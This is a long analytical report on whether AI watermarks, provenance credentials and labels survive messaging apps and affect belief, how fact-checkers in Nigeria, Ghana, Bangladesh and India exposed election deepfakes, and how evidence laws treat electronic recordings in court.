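An election commission could send its results notices as business messages and, if Adobe is right, every recipient could check the signature. A fact-checker could ask readers to send suspicious files as documents, but this would help only if the reader had an uncompressed copy, and most people who forward a clip received it compressed. Neither approach would help with the forged voice note, because its maker could play the cloned voice into WhatsApp's recorder and start with a clean file.

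A watermark is more likely than a manifest to survive sharing, but older watermarks were fragile. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) tested free tools for hiding marks in pictures. Some wrote the mark into the smallest digit of each pixel's value, which compression readily changes. All the marks survived on Flickr and Google+, which didn't compress pictures, but none reliably survived on Instagram or LinkedIn.

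Companies now design watermarks to withstand compression, and these marks do well in laboratory tests. Outside the laboratory, a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms in 2026, partly as screenshots, and fact-checkers could still detect its SynthID mark, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This shows that a mark can survive such treatment, but not how often it does, because if the mark had been lost there would have been no SynthID success to report.

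Reading the mark can also go wrong. The Intercept (2026) saved an image that the White House had posted on X and got contradictory answers when it asked Google's Gemini app whether the image contained a SynthID mark. Lead Stories (2026) found that the app could also confuse results within a single chat. In such cases the mark may be intact, and the chatbot may be at fault. A fact-checker would do better to use Google's separate detector site and keep a record of the result.

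A proper test of WhatsApp wouldn't be difficult. It could follow *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace images to their generators. The researchers sent AI images through Facebook, Telegram and WeChat with the default settings and then downloaded them. On WeChat, they pasted each image into the chat instead of sending it as a file or an original, so that the app would treat it like an everyday photo.

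A newsroom could test whether marks survive sharing on WhatsApp with two phones and a few dozen images that have both a manifest and a watermark. It would send each image as a photo and as a document, forward it several times, and check every copy for both marks. The results might differ between Android and iPhone, and the newsroom would have to repeat the test whenever WhatsApp changed its compression.

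### Labels inside messaging apps

WhatsApp has begun to add an AI label, so far only for channels, which are public feeds that administrators use to send updates to followers. According to *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026) from WABetaInfo, a site that tracks test versions of the app, an administrator adds the label by pressing and holding an update and choosing "Add AI content label". Followers then see a small "AI content" tag in the corner of the message without having to tap anything, and the administrator can't remove it later.

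At the end of August 2026, only some people who test early versions of WhatsApp had the feature. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026) reported a similar rollout on iPhones. In some countries the law requires administrators to use the label, and the app tells them so. The app may also detect AI content and apply the label automatically, though WABetaInfo doesn't explain how.

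The label covers any use of AI, even for minor refinements, so a photo of a real rally brightened with AI gets the same two-word label as an invented speech. It is unclear whether the label stays on an update when a follower forwards it to a private chat. If it doesn't, the label will be missing from the chats where the update is hardest for others to correct.

Since September 2026, Google's texting app, Google Messages, has been able to read Content Credentials in the photos, videos and audio that people receive, according to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026). The user presses and holds the message, taps "Info" and scrolls down to "How this was made". This section may show that a camera took the photo, that somebody edited it with AI, or that the app can't determine whether the editing involved AI. The section doesn't appear if the file has no credentials.

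Of the two features, only this one works in private conversations, and it could help a careful person who already has doubts. It won't warn anyone else, because nothing on the message prompts the user to look. It also works only on Android phones, not in the web version.

Google lets people send pictures at original quality or in a smaller version that uses less data. People who pay for data by the megabyte have good reason to choose the smaller version, which could also invalidate the manifest. In India and Kenya, where many people get news on WhatsApp, the feature will in any case miss most forwarded clips.

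### What labels do to belief

Experiments suggest that a viewer is somewhat less likely to believe a fake if the mark survives, the platform reads it and the viewer sees a label.

One of the most informative studies is *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, mostly about politics. Six posts had real news photos, and six had images made or altered with AI. A third of the participants saw no labels. The others saw three of the six AI images labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Everyone rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

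Labels lowered belief in the AI images by about 0.09 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the two labels worked about equally well. The effect is modest, and many people presumably still believed what they saw. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare it with American results from 2023, in which the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and the blunter "Manipulated" by 0.27.

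People who had seen labels also rated unlabelled images 0.019 points more authentic, perhaps because they assumed that any fake would have had a warning. This effect is about a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect, but it applies to many more posts when platforms label only a few.

If a share *c* of AI posts has labels, the average change in belief in AI posts is

−0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*)

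The two effects cancel out when *c* is about 17%. Below that, labels would make people believe AI posts slightly more on average:

| Share of AI posts with a label | Average change in belief in AI posts |
|---|---|
| 40% (Bangladeshi campaign videos on Facebook) | −0.025 |
| 14% (Indicator's images on Instagram) | +0.003 |
| 5.5% (Bangladeshi campaign videos on YouTube) | +0.013 |

This is a rough illustration of a risk, not a forecast. For unlabelled AI images alone, the gain was 0.011 points and could have been chance. Using that figure would lower the break-even point to about 11%. People who rarely see a label may also infer less from its absence than participants who saw three in a few minutes. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and most were highly educated.

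The clearest gain was for genuine photos, at 0.024 points. This could help honest witnesses, but it could also help people who post old riot footage with a false caption, since that footage is genuine too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment that covered this case. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, as intended, but made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. People also became more sceptical of true claims that came with labelled AI images.

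This finding matters in Bangladesh, where about 88% of the election falsehoods in Raso's count did not involve AI. Better AI labelling could make most of them a little more convincing. A label saying "This notice doesn't check whether the caption is true" might reduce this effect, but it would be hard to fit on a phone screen.

Viewers can also disbelieve a picture and still accept its message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an AI, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The argument was about equally persuasive in all three groups. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that British readers judged a labelled text less accurate, but the label had few wider effects.

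Both experiments used text, so they are weaker evidence about video. But they suggest how viewers might respond to the invented shopkeeper in Bangladesh who complained about party members eating without paying. A viewer could learn from the label that he doesn't exist and still think less of the party.

### Whether labels reduce sharing

On WhatsApp, what people forward matters as much as what they believe, and plain AI labels seem to have little effect on forwarding. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made participants more likely to think a post was AI-made, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. Participants trusted some designs more than others.

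Labels that warn of harm may work better than labels that only disclose AI origin. *Unspectacular Feed* cites earlier research which found that origin labels had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post, and that warnings of deception were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

Platforms can't easily act on this because someone has to judge whether a post is deceptive before the platform can warn about it, whereas software can add "AI-generated" automatically when it finds a mark. That judgement requires people who know the language and the politics, and they are scarce where the warning would help most. Most of this research also measures what people say they would do, and people who say they wouldn't share a video may still share it.

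No published experiment seems to have tested AI labels specifically on viewers in Africa or South Asia. *Labeling Synthetic Content* comes partly from the University of Colombo in Sri Lanka, but it doesn't report results for South Asian viewers separately. For *Deepfakes in the Global South*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues held workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers and others in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. The workshops covered the harm deepfakes do, not how viewers respond to labels.

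Nigerian specialists have had to rely on foreign results too. *Can We Trust AI Labels*, by DAIDAC, a project of the centre behind the fact-checking service Dubawa, draws on a German-led survey of 1,300 people and concludes that labels make people more cautious but not necessarily more accurate. It recommends teaching people to judge media for themselves, for example with a game on Dubawa's WhatsApp chatbot that lets them practise telling real pictures from AI-made ones. People can play it in the app where they receive forwarded clips, whether or not those clips still have a mark.

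The German and American results may not hold elsewhere. A label in English could mean little to a Bengali speaker, and people who distrust their government may distrust a warning it requires. The experiments also tested written labels on posts people saw on their own screens. India requires a spoken disclosure at the start of synthetic audio, but no experiment seems to have tested whether passengers in a noisy minibus would notice one, or believe the recording any less if they did.

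## How fact-checkers settled election fakes in South Asia and Africa

Few forwarded clips still have a readable provenance mark, so fact-checkers in South Asia and Africa have mostly had to settle election fakes by other means. Their published reports often list the tools they tried and the evidence that convinced them, which gives some idea of how much the tools contributed.

### Two recordings from Nigeria in 2023

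The audio attributed to Atiku Abubakar appeared on 24 February 2023, the day before the presidential vote, and spread on Twitter and WhatsApp. In it, he seems to discuss rigging the election with his running mate, Ifeanyi Okowa, and the governor of Sokoto State, Aminu Tambuwal. The Nigerian news site TheCable debunked it the same day. Shibayan (2023), in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*, noticed that the conversation was incoherent and had odd pauses and changes in background noise. The voice that said "rig" matched none of the three men. Shibayan concluded that someone had joined clips from old speeches. Atiku's campaign gave the same explanation, according to the newspaper Leadership.

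TheCable also ran the audio through Deepware, an online deepfake scanner, and reported that it was more than 90% manipulated. CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections* gives a Deepware score of 97% fake and reaches the same verdict. The second score adds little evidence because both came from the same tool.

If the two fact-checks are right that the Atiku recording was made from joined clips, it was a cheapfake, meaning a fake made without AI, and marks on AI output could not have exposed it. TheCable and many others have called it a deepfake, but TheCable used a dictionary definition that covers any convincing alteration, with or without AI. Hannah Ajakaiye, a Nigerian fact-checker, told the Institute for Security and Technology that the audio had some impact on people's perceptions, but she inferred this from how widely it spread.

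Five weeks later, after the vote, the news site Peoples Gazette released another recording. In this phone call, a voice like that of Labour Party candidate Peter Obi asks Bishop David Oyedepo, who founded one of Nigeria's largest churches, to pass a message to Christian voters.

This is almost certainly the Nigerian recording that WITNESS's network of experts couldn't reach a verdict on. anlen and Wojciak blame the recording's poor quality and don't name the speakers, but they cite a Peoples Gazette post whose ID number shows it was posted on 1 April 2023. TheCable had debunked the Atiku audio in February. Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives* also treats the two as separate recordings.

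PRNigeria (2023) was more confident about the Obi call than WITNESS's experts were. It ran the call through Deepware, which found no sign of AI. Three voice experts, from an intelligence service, a forensic agency and a private consultancy, separately judged the voices to be real. PRNigeria also checked details in the conversation, such as Oyedepo's mention of a talk he had titled "Nigeria Going Forward". A quick search confirmed that the talk existed.

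Each of these findings has a weakness. A forger could have looked up the same details, PRNigeria doesn't name its experts, and a clean result from one scanner proves little. The Labour Party's first reaction may be better evidence. Its campaign spokesman described the audio as a private conversation between the two men and defended what Obi had said, according to ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation*. But the spokesman may have assumed the call was real. Obi then denied it and his party called it a deepfake, BusinessDay reported. His lawyers threatened to sue, but in 2025 a spokesman said Obi had never intended to go to court. Peoples Gazette (2025), which reported this, has an obvious interest in the matter.

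The published evidence suggests that the call was genuine but does not settle the question. The post had 6.9 million views by noon on 2 April, according to PRNigeria, and 10.3 million by 10 April.

### Finding the original video

Forgers have kept using Obi's image as Nigeria approaches its early 2027 election. DUBAWA's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections* mentions a fake picture from July 2025. A video also seemed to show him reading an open letter praising Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso.

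DUBAWA tried Deepware and WeVerify on this video, and neither conclusively detected a fake. The fact-checkers then used Google Lens, which searches for matching pictures, and found a broadcast from 2 January 2025 with the same footage and news ticker. In the broadcast, Obi talks only about governance in Nigeria, so the fact-checkers could see exactly what the forger had replaced. DUBAWA also found it suspicious that the fake's voice had a forced foreign accent and that the mouth was blurred and out of sync with the sound.

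A more complicated case came in May 2026, when a video spread on TikTok, Facebook and X. In it, the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, plays three WhatsApp voice notes and reacts to them. In the notes, a speaker who sounds like President Bola Tinubu boasts that he will win a second term and says he doesn't want to end the country's insecurity, because it helps his party raise money. Someone sent the video to DUBAWA on WhatsApp and asked for a fact-check.

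DUBAWA's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) describes how fact-checkers searched VeryDarkMan's own accounts and found the original video on Instagram, posted on 26 May. In it, he reacts to an old campaign clip in which Tinubu promises electricity and tells people not to vote for him again if he breaks the promise. Somebody had replaced the campaign clip with the voice notes.

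DUBAWA then separated the three notes and submitted them to Hiya's detector, which scores a recording's authenticity out of 100. The notes scored 45, 2 and 48. For comparison, DUBAWA also submitted two genuine speeches by Tinubu, which scored 97 and 77.

Testing genuine speeches is a good habit and takes a newsroom a few minutes. A score of 45 means little until the checker knows how the tool scores the same man's real voice. But the speeches came from television, while the notes had passed through WhatsApp, a phone speaker and TikTok, or at least were made to sound that way. Poor sound could explain part of the gap in scores. A genuine voice note played on one phone and filmed with another would have been a fairer comparison.

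The audible clues were less consistent. DUBAWA found the voice suspicious because it flowed smoothly without pauses or breaths, but a second detector reported "unnatural pauses" in the same audio. TheCable had also treated unusual pauses as a sign of forgery in the Atiku recording. A listener who already doubts the speaker can find almost any pattern of pauses suspicious.

The Instagram video proves only that VeryDarkMan never played the notes, since someone could have inserted a genuine leak. But it removed the notes' only apparent source, and the scores and the broken sentences in the notes then made forgery by far the most likely explanation. The forger helped the fact-checkers by putting the three notes inside a video they could trace. If he had sent them to a few WhatsApp groups on their own, DUBAWA would have had no original to find.

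### Recognising a voice

In Ghana, fact-checkers had only audio to examine. A "leaked secret recording" appeared on 3 December 2024, four days before the presidential election, and spread on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. In it, Mahamudu Bawumia, the vice-president and a candidate, seemed to call Ghanaians "gullible and weak-minded".

Asiedu (2024), writing for the American site PolitiFact in *'Leaked recording' of Ghana Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia making disparaging remarks inauthentic*, rated the claim false because the audio didn't match Bawumia's natural speaking pattern. The article came out on 11 December, four days after the vote. According to PolitiFact, the local fact-checker Ghana Fact had published its finding on 6 December, the day before the vote, with the more cautious wording "likely to be inauthentic". Ghana Fact also debunked an AI-generated recording in which Bawumia's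 rival, John Mahama, seemed to insult voters.

Ghana Fact's wording seems about right for evidence of this kind. Someone who has listened to a politician for years may hear at once that something is wrong with a recording, but can't easily show readers what they heard. A genuine recording may also sound wrong if the politician was tired or angry.

Judging by ear will probably become less useful as voice cloning improves. Olga Yurkova of the Ukrainian fact-checking group StopFake says ordinary listening works mostly for low-quality fakes, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* (2024). Even in 2024, one minute of recorded speech and a $5-a-month tool could be enough to make a convincing clone. A listener who knows the politics may still notice a phrase the candidate would never use or a mistake in a local name.

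### An invented witness in Bangladesh

On 10 January 2026, a month before Bangladesh's election, a Facebook page called Uttorbongo Television posted a video of a woman who appears to have a disability. She says BNP leaders took money from her to arrange a disability allowance card, then threatened her when she asked for it back. The page had started in 2021 as "Human Help" and changed its name several times. By January it had more than 90,000 followers and 35 videos that Dismislab judged to be made or edited with AI.

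Dismislab's researchers looked for visual errors first. According to The Daily Star, they found unusually smooth faces, skin folds that changed shape as people spoke, people who didn't seem to blink, and background lettering that resembled Bangla but formed no real words. They also used Google's SynthID checker, which found a watermark showing that AI had created or edited the audio and video, and DeepFake-O-Meter, which estimated the probability of a fake. The Daily Star reports these results for the page's videos in general, without linking them specifically to the video of the woman.

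This is one of the few election cases in the region where a watermark clearly helped, and it fits the advocates' argument. Whoever ran the page used a convenient commercial tool and apparently didn't try to remove the watermark.

Another outlet, The Dissent, found that the woman's face appeared to be that of Rikta, a garment worker injured when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013. Journalists at Prothom Alo also noticed the resemblance. No watermark could have revealed it, and a forensic laboratory abroad would have been much less likely to recognise a survivor of the disaster, which is well known in Bangladesh. The discovery changed the story from an AI video about corruption to the misuse of a real person's injury. It shows that this woman did not witness a BNP leader taking such a payment, but it doesn't rule out that one did.

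### Candidates who hadn't withdrawn

Forgers have also faked announcements by candidates on polling day. On the morning of Bangladesh's election on 7 January 2024, a deepfake video spread that seemed to show Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in the Gaibandha-1 constituency, withdrawing from the race. The video confused many voters, according to Prothom Alo.

Fake withdrawal announcements appeared again on polling day in 2026. Raso describes AI-generated videos of at least two independent candidates, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur in Narayanganj-2 and Samiran Dewan in Khagrachhari, in which each seemed to withdraw and ask people to vote for a rival. A false post made without AI also claimed that a BNP candidate in Barguna-2 had pulled out.

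In Pakistan, a forger put an AI-made voice over a real video of a candidate, making the candidate seem to call for a boycott of the February 2024 general election, according to GIJN. The video of Obi and Traoré used the same technique, and a search for the original footage could expose this fake in the same way.

A video that falsely shows a candidate withdrawing should be one of the easiest fakes to settle, because a reporter can phone the candidate, who has every reason to answer. If he says he is still running, that largely resolves the question. He can also post a denial from the account his supporters already follow. A phone call is much less useful for checking what someone said in private. Atiku and Obi both denied the recordings attributed to them, but fact-checkers supported only Atiku's denial.

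Speed is the main problem with polling-day fakes. If a video appears at eight in the morning and a fact-checker needs three hours to reach the candidate, write up the result and publish it, many of the voters who saw the video may have voted by then, and they cannot vote again. The fact-checker will probably have other claims to check that morning too. In the two days before the 2026 vote, Bangladesh's nine fact-checking organisations dealt with about 48 false election claims a day, or more than five each.

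### India's WhatsApp tipline

India's fact-checkers set up a shared service so that each newsroom wouldn't have to find its own experts. The service, called the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, opened in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the national election. It belongs to an alliance of fact-checkers and other organisations then called the Misinformation Combat Alliance. Meta helped launch the unit (Meta, *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline*, 2024).

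The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, explained its procedure a few months later. According to Raina (2024), in *Year of elections*, it works as follows:

1. A member of the public sends a suspicious audio or video file to the unit's WhatsApp number. A bot guides them and offers short videos on how to spot fakes, in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu.
2. Staff review the file. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detectors, some of them free and others from partner companies.
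3. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the unit sends the file to outside forensic experts.
4. The unit writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the person who submitted the file.

How strict the three-tool rule is depends on how many tools the staff run. Suppose each tool catches 60% of AI-made clips and wrongly flags 15% of genuine ones, and the tools make their errors independently:

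| Tools run | AI-made clips sent to experts | Genuine clips sent to experts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 68% | 3% |
| 8 | 95% | 11% |

With three tools, all of them have to flag a clip, so most fakes would never reach an expert, whereas nearly all fakes would with eight tools, along with a manageable number of genuine clips. Real detectors tend to fail on the same noisy files, so the actual figures would differ. The rule saves the experts' time, but unless staff make exceptions, a fake that most of the tools miss never reaches the people best able to catch it.

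Sending the report back to the person who asked is probably the unit's best idea. She can forward it to the family group where the clip appeared, which no newsroom could reach. The unit checks only whether media is synthetic, so a real video with a false caption could pass its test. To cover this gap, it adds fact-checks from its partners, which in 2024 were 12 media organisations working in several Indian languages. The partners also help with translation and explain which rumours are common in their regions.

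During the 2024 election, the tipline received hundreds of different audio and video files, most of them videos. The unit doesn't count images, so this total excludes any forged photocards. The unit also reported some of the misuse it found to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, which banned a series of users. Banning a user has a more lasting effect than a single debunk, though the user can move to another service.

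Hundreds of files is a small number for an electorate of nearly a billion people. Raina doesn't give a typical response time, so it's hard to know how many senders got an answer while their clips were still circulating.

The unit still seems to exist. Its parent body, now the Trusted Information Alliance, lists it among its initiatives and invites people to report harmful deepfakes. Deepfakes Analysis Unit's *Who are we?* names Meta as its supporter. *What is the DAU* (March 2026), by Tattle, the Indian technology group that built the unit's open-source software, describes work on how to release the unit's data ethically, including interviews with potential users. The data could be valuable to developers because it would contain clips that Indians had actually forwarded, many of them with an expert's verdict.

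### What did most of the work

For the withdrawal videos and the Pakistani boycott clip, the published accounts don't explain how anyone exposed the fake. The other six cases compare as follows:

| Case | Where it spread | Tools tried | What did most to settle it | Time to a published check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atiku audio, Nigeria | Twitter, WhatsApp | Deepware | Audible joins between old speeches | Same day |
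| Obi and Oyedepo call, Nigeria | Twitter | Deepware; detectors in WITNESS's network | Still disputed | One day, but others disagreed |
| Bawumia audio, Ghana | Facebook, TikTok, YouTube | None reported | His way of speaking | Three days |
| Obi and Traoré video, Nigeria | Online | Deepware, WeVerify | The original broadcast | Not reported |
| Accusing woman, Bangladesh | Facebook | SynthID and DeepFake-O-Meter, on the page's videos generally | A survivor's face, with support from the tools | Within three weeks |
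| Tinubu voice notes, Nigeria | TikTok, Facebook, X, WhatsApp | Hiya and one other detector | The original Instagram video, with support from the tools | About two days |

Fact-checkers reached a verdict in five of the six cases. The main evidence was an original video in two of them and knowledge of a voice or face in another two. In the Atiku case, the fact-checker could hear the joins. No detector settled a case by itself, and in the Obi and Traoré case the tools were inconclusive. Tools helped with the Tinubu check and probably helped most with the Bangladeshi page, where a watermark confirmed what researchers already suspected.

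None of the five verdicts depended mainly on a phone call, although the Atiku campaign's explanation was consistent with the fact-checks. Calls may matter more than the published fact-checks show, because a reporter who calls a candidate's office and learns that a clip is false may then look for evidence that readers can see.

Six cases are far too few for a general rule, and they aren't a random sample. Fact-checkers mostly publish the cases they can solve. They may also emphasise an original video, which readers can understand, over a detector's score. Audio without pictures is probably common among the cases that never become articles. Four of the six cases that WITNESS studied in depth in its pilot were audio.

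The sample suggests that a small newsroom should first pay for a reporter who knows the local politicians, can search for old footage and has a good list of phone numbers. Such a reporter would have been useful in nearly all of these cases. A subscription to a better detector might have helped with the Obi call, but WITNESS's experts already had some of the best detectors available and still couldn't decide.

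### Whether the correction reached anyone

Fact-checkers reached verdicts on these fakes, but their reports don't show whether voters heard about them. The most popular video on the Uttorbongo Television page, in which an AI-made fruit seller criticises the BNP, had more than 8 million views when Dismislab reported on it. There seem to be no published figures on how many of those viewers later saw a correction. Prothom Alo later reported that the page had gained more followers.

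The Tinubu case shows how a false account can persist after fact-checkers have disproved it. The presidency threatened legal action over the audio and cited the altered clip. VeryDarkMan said someone had paid for the video to make him look guilty of treason. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, says he circulated the audio. The forger created that impression, and DUBAWA found the opposite. The entry's summary is AI-generated and dates from 27 May, before DUBAWA had finished its work.

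Most Ghanaian news media limited the spread of the Bawumia audio simply by not reporting on it. A fact-checker has to make a similar choice. If she debunks a clip that only a few groups have seen, she may introduce it to thousands of people, but if she waits until it is popular, her correction will come late. DUBAWA's WhatsApp requests help with this choice even before anyone checks the file, because several requests about one clip suggest that it is spreading where nobody can count the views.

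A newsroom can rarely prove that a candidate never said something, so GIJN's experts advise journalists to begin a correction with a verified clip of what the candidate has said on the same subject. This also works on radio, where a presenter can play the real clip first and then describe the fake without airing it.

Africa Check, one of the continent's oldest fact-checking organisations, has tried to reach people who are offline. It lets other outlets republish its work free of charge and discusses its findings on radio and television (Van Wyk, 2020). Corrections of this kind may be the only ones that could reach minibus passengers who heard a forged voice note on someone else's phone.

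### The people who do the checking

All these cases relied on a small workforce. In mid-2019, Africa Check, one of the better-known fact-checking organisations, had 24 full-time and four part-time employees in South Africa, Senegal, Nigeria and Kenya, an average of seven per country. By June 2025, there were about 450 such organisations in more than 100 countries, according to a study carried by allAfrica.

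Fact-checkers interviewed in four African countries face obstacles that a better detector wouldn't remove. One obstacle is that the same claims return every few years, so fact-checkers have to debunk old falsehoods again while new ones appear. A searchable archive helps with old footage, but somebody still has to notice the match, confirm that the caption is wrong this time too, and publish again. Many fact-checkers have therefore turned to "prebunking", which means warning people about common tricks before an election starts.

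Fact-checkers also have difficulty with closed WhatsApp groups. They usually learn of a claim only when a group member sends it to them, often after it has spread, and they cannot see how many people received it. Tiplines help, but they depend on users who are already suspicious enough to ask.

Access to officials may matter even more for checking genuine recordings and election results. A forged results sheet takes minutes to disprove with the election office's help, but could take days without it. In Cameroon, officials rarely cooperate and eyewitnesses are often too afraid to speak. In Kenya, many politicians and officials ignore requests for comment on viral claims, some because they think the media is against them. Kenyan fact-checkers also reported harassment and intimidation. An article from Poynter (2022) links the spread of misinformation partly to public officials who release too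 little reliable information, despite right-to-information laws.

Fact-checkers also can't do much about the people behind a fake. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs the Bangladeshi research company Digitally Right, told Prothom Alo that identifying the accounts that spread disinformation isn't difficult. Finding out who controls them requires investigations fact-checkers cannot carry out. Uttorbongo Television's page, for instance, listed seven administrators in Bangladesh without naming them.

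Newsrooms are also short of money. allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026) reports a speech in which Dapo Olorunyomi, chief executive of the centre behind DUBAWA, said digital platforms had disrupted the media's business model, contributing to poor pay for journalists and weaker news institutions. He also called for wider access to verification tools and described legal pressure on the media, including the use of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act. Journalists who fear prosecution may hesitate to publish even a well-supported verdict about a powerful politician.

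Many fact-checkers have depended partly on funding from Meta, whose apps carry much of the material they check. By 2024, Meta was paying fact-checking organisations in more than 110 countries to review posts on Facebook and its other platforms. In January 2025, it announced that it would end this programme in the United States. A similar decision for Africa or South Asia could take away a newsroom's income regardless of how good its work is or how soon the next election is.

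The programme also affects what fact-checkers have time to check. When they rate a Facebook post as false, Meta can immediately show it to fewer people. It can't do the same for a voice note in an encrypted WhatsApp group. A newsroom that needs Meta's payments therefore has good reason to spend its time on public Facebook posts, even if the clip that worries its readers most is on WhatsApp.

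## Whether courts and election bodies can use the evidence

Ghana Fact only had to assess the Bawumia audio, which it called "likely to be inauthentic". A court hearing an election dispute must also decide whether to act on a recording, while one side's lawyers try to have it excluded or explain it away.

Suppose a losing candidate has a voice note in which an election official seems to accept money to change a count. The judge has to decide whether the law lets her consider it (*admissibility*), whether it is a real and unaltered recording of that official (*authenticity*), and whether it establishes the allegation (*proof*). The official may have been joking, or may have taken the money and changed nothing. Technical tools mostly help with authenticity:

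| Evidence | Admissibility | Authenticity | Proof of the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | India requires a hash in a certificate | The file hasn't changed since someone first computed the hash | None |
| Valid Content Credentials | May help identify the device, but don't replace a certificate | The signed content hasn't changed since signing | Little, though a reliable time or place could help |
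| AI watermark found | No direct effect | Strong evidence that a company's AI tool processed the file | None, though it may weaken the case |
| No AI watermark found | No direct effect | Very little | None |
| Detector score | Usually needs an expert to present it | Some, if the expert knows how often the detector errs on similar files | None |

Even a genuine recording of a bribe may not be enough to overturn an election. Under the Electoral Act that governed Nigeria's 2023 vote, a court could not annul an election over breaches that didn't substantially affect the result.

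### Rules written for office computers

India's evidence law of 2023, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, replaced an act from 1872. Section 63, which appears in full on India Code, the government's database of statutes, lets a court accept a copy of an electronic record without the original if four conditions hold:

1. Someone with lawful control of the device regularly used it for some activity at the time.
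2. Information of this kind regularly went into the device in the ordinary course of that activity.
3. The device worked properly, or its faults didn't affect the record.
4. The record reproduces that information or comes from it.

Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh have almost the same conditions for admitting electronic evidence. These conditions suit a bank's ledger better than a forwarded voice note. A woman who received the note in a family group can say that her phone was working and that she often gets voice notes. She knows nothing about the phone or program that made this one, and the conditions don't require evidence about either.

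In India, a witness who filmed soldiers at a checkpoint would also need a certificate in two parts. In Part A she gives her name and address, the phone's make, colour and identifying number, and the file's hash. In Part B an expert gives the same details about the phone and the hash. This could deter her, since the certificate would name her even if her video didn't.

Kenya has two rules on electronic evidence that are hard to reconcile. Section 106B, reproduced in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Database of Legislation*, describes a certificate from a person responsible for the device. Section 78A, which parliament added in 2014, requires courts to admit electronic material and consider its reliability when they weigh it, but doesn't mention a certificate.

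*Admission of Electronic Evidence* (Rutenberg, Kiptinness and Sugow, 2021) shows that the courts have disagreed about whether the certificate is mandatory. In 2013 the High Court treated a missing certificate as a technicality, but in 2015 the Court of Appeal called the certificate mandatory. A petitioner would be unwise to go to court without one. *William Odhiambo Oduol v Independent Electoral & Boundaries Commission* (2013), available on Election Judgments, quotes a ruling that excluded a CD because it had no certificate. In a dispute over the 2017 election, also on Election Judgments, the court considered a single photograph under both sections.

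Rutenberg and colleagues want parliament to repeal section 106B, partly because the other side in a case may be better placed to supply the certificate it requires. For example, a candidate who wants to use footage from an election commission's camera might need a signature from the commission she is suing.

Nigeria's *Evidence (Amendment) Act, 2023* made explicit that a "computer" includes a mobile phone. It also added section 84B, which admits electronic records that meet the conditions, but left most of section 84 in place. Ajileye, in *Overview of Evidence (Amendment) Act 2023*, points out that Nigeria now has one set of rules from Britain and another from India. TheNigeriaLawyer's *Further Reflections on the Admissibility of Electronic Public Documents in Nigeria* raises the question of whether courts must still apply their older certification requirements to electronic public records.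 The answer could affect a candidate who relies on results published online.

Bangladesh's 2022 amendment defines digital records broadly enough to include phone data, CCTV and drone footage. *The Admissibility of Electronic Evidence and its Impending Challenges in Bangladesh* (Khatun, 2022) numbers the main provisions 65A and 65B, while UNODC's *Electronic Evidence Country Fiche* numbers them 64A and 64B. The UNODC document also says section 81A requires courts to presume that a properly kept digital record is genuine, but Khatun says that section covers only digital gazettes. If Khatun is right, section 81A does not require courts to presume that a forwarded voice note is genuine.

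According to both accounts, a Bangladeshi court may presume that someone sent a digital message, but not who sent it. Kenya has a similar rule for emails. Somebody therefore has to connect the recording to a person by other means, such as a witness or call records.

### A WhatsApp clip with a matching hash

Suppose the voice note about the bribed official reaches an Indian court after the following events:

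- On 2 May, someone records it or makes it with a cloned voice.
- Over the next week, people forward it through five WhatsApp groups.
- On 10 May, police seize a group member's phone, copy the clip and compute a SHA-256 hash that begins 9c41.
- On 20 September, an expert computes the hash of the copy in court. It is the same from beginning to end.

The hash match practically rules out any change to the clip between 10 May and 20 September. It does not show whether the clip was changed in the eight days before the seizure. A cloned voice would also pass this test, because the police would have hashed the fake and the expert would have found the same fake four months later.

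The certificate doesn't fill this gap, because the expert could truthfully complete Part B for a deepfake. The form requires the device and the hash, not an opinion on whether the conversation took place or AI made the voice.

A hash mismatch can also mislead. If WhatsApp compressed the clip again when someone sent it to another group, that copy would have a different hash even though it sounded the same. The lawyers would then have to compare the audio itself.

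Most litigants may not realise how much the date of the first hash matters. In a hypothetical case on TaxGuru, an Indian tax and law site, a company produces camera footage of a warehouse fire with a valid certificate. The other side's lawyer asks for the hash taken when the footage was extracted and the names of everyone who had access to the storage device before it reached the laboratory. The company has neither, so the court can admit the footage but has little reason to trust it.

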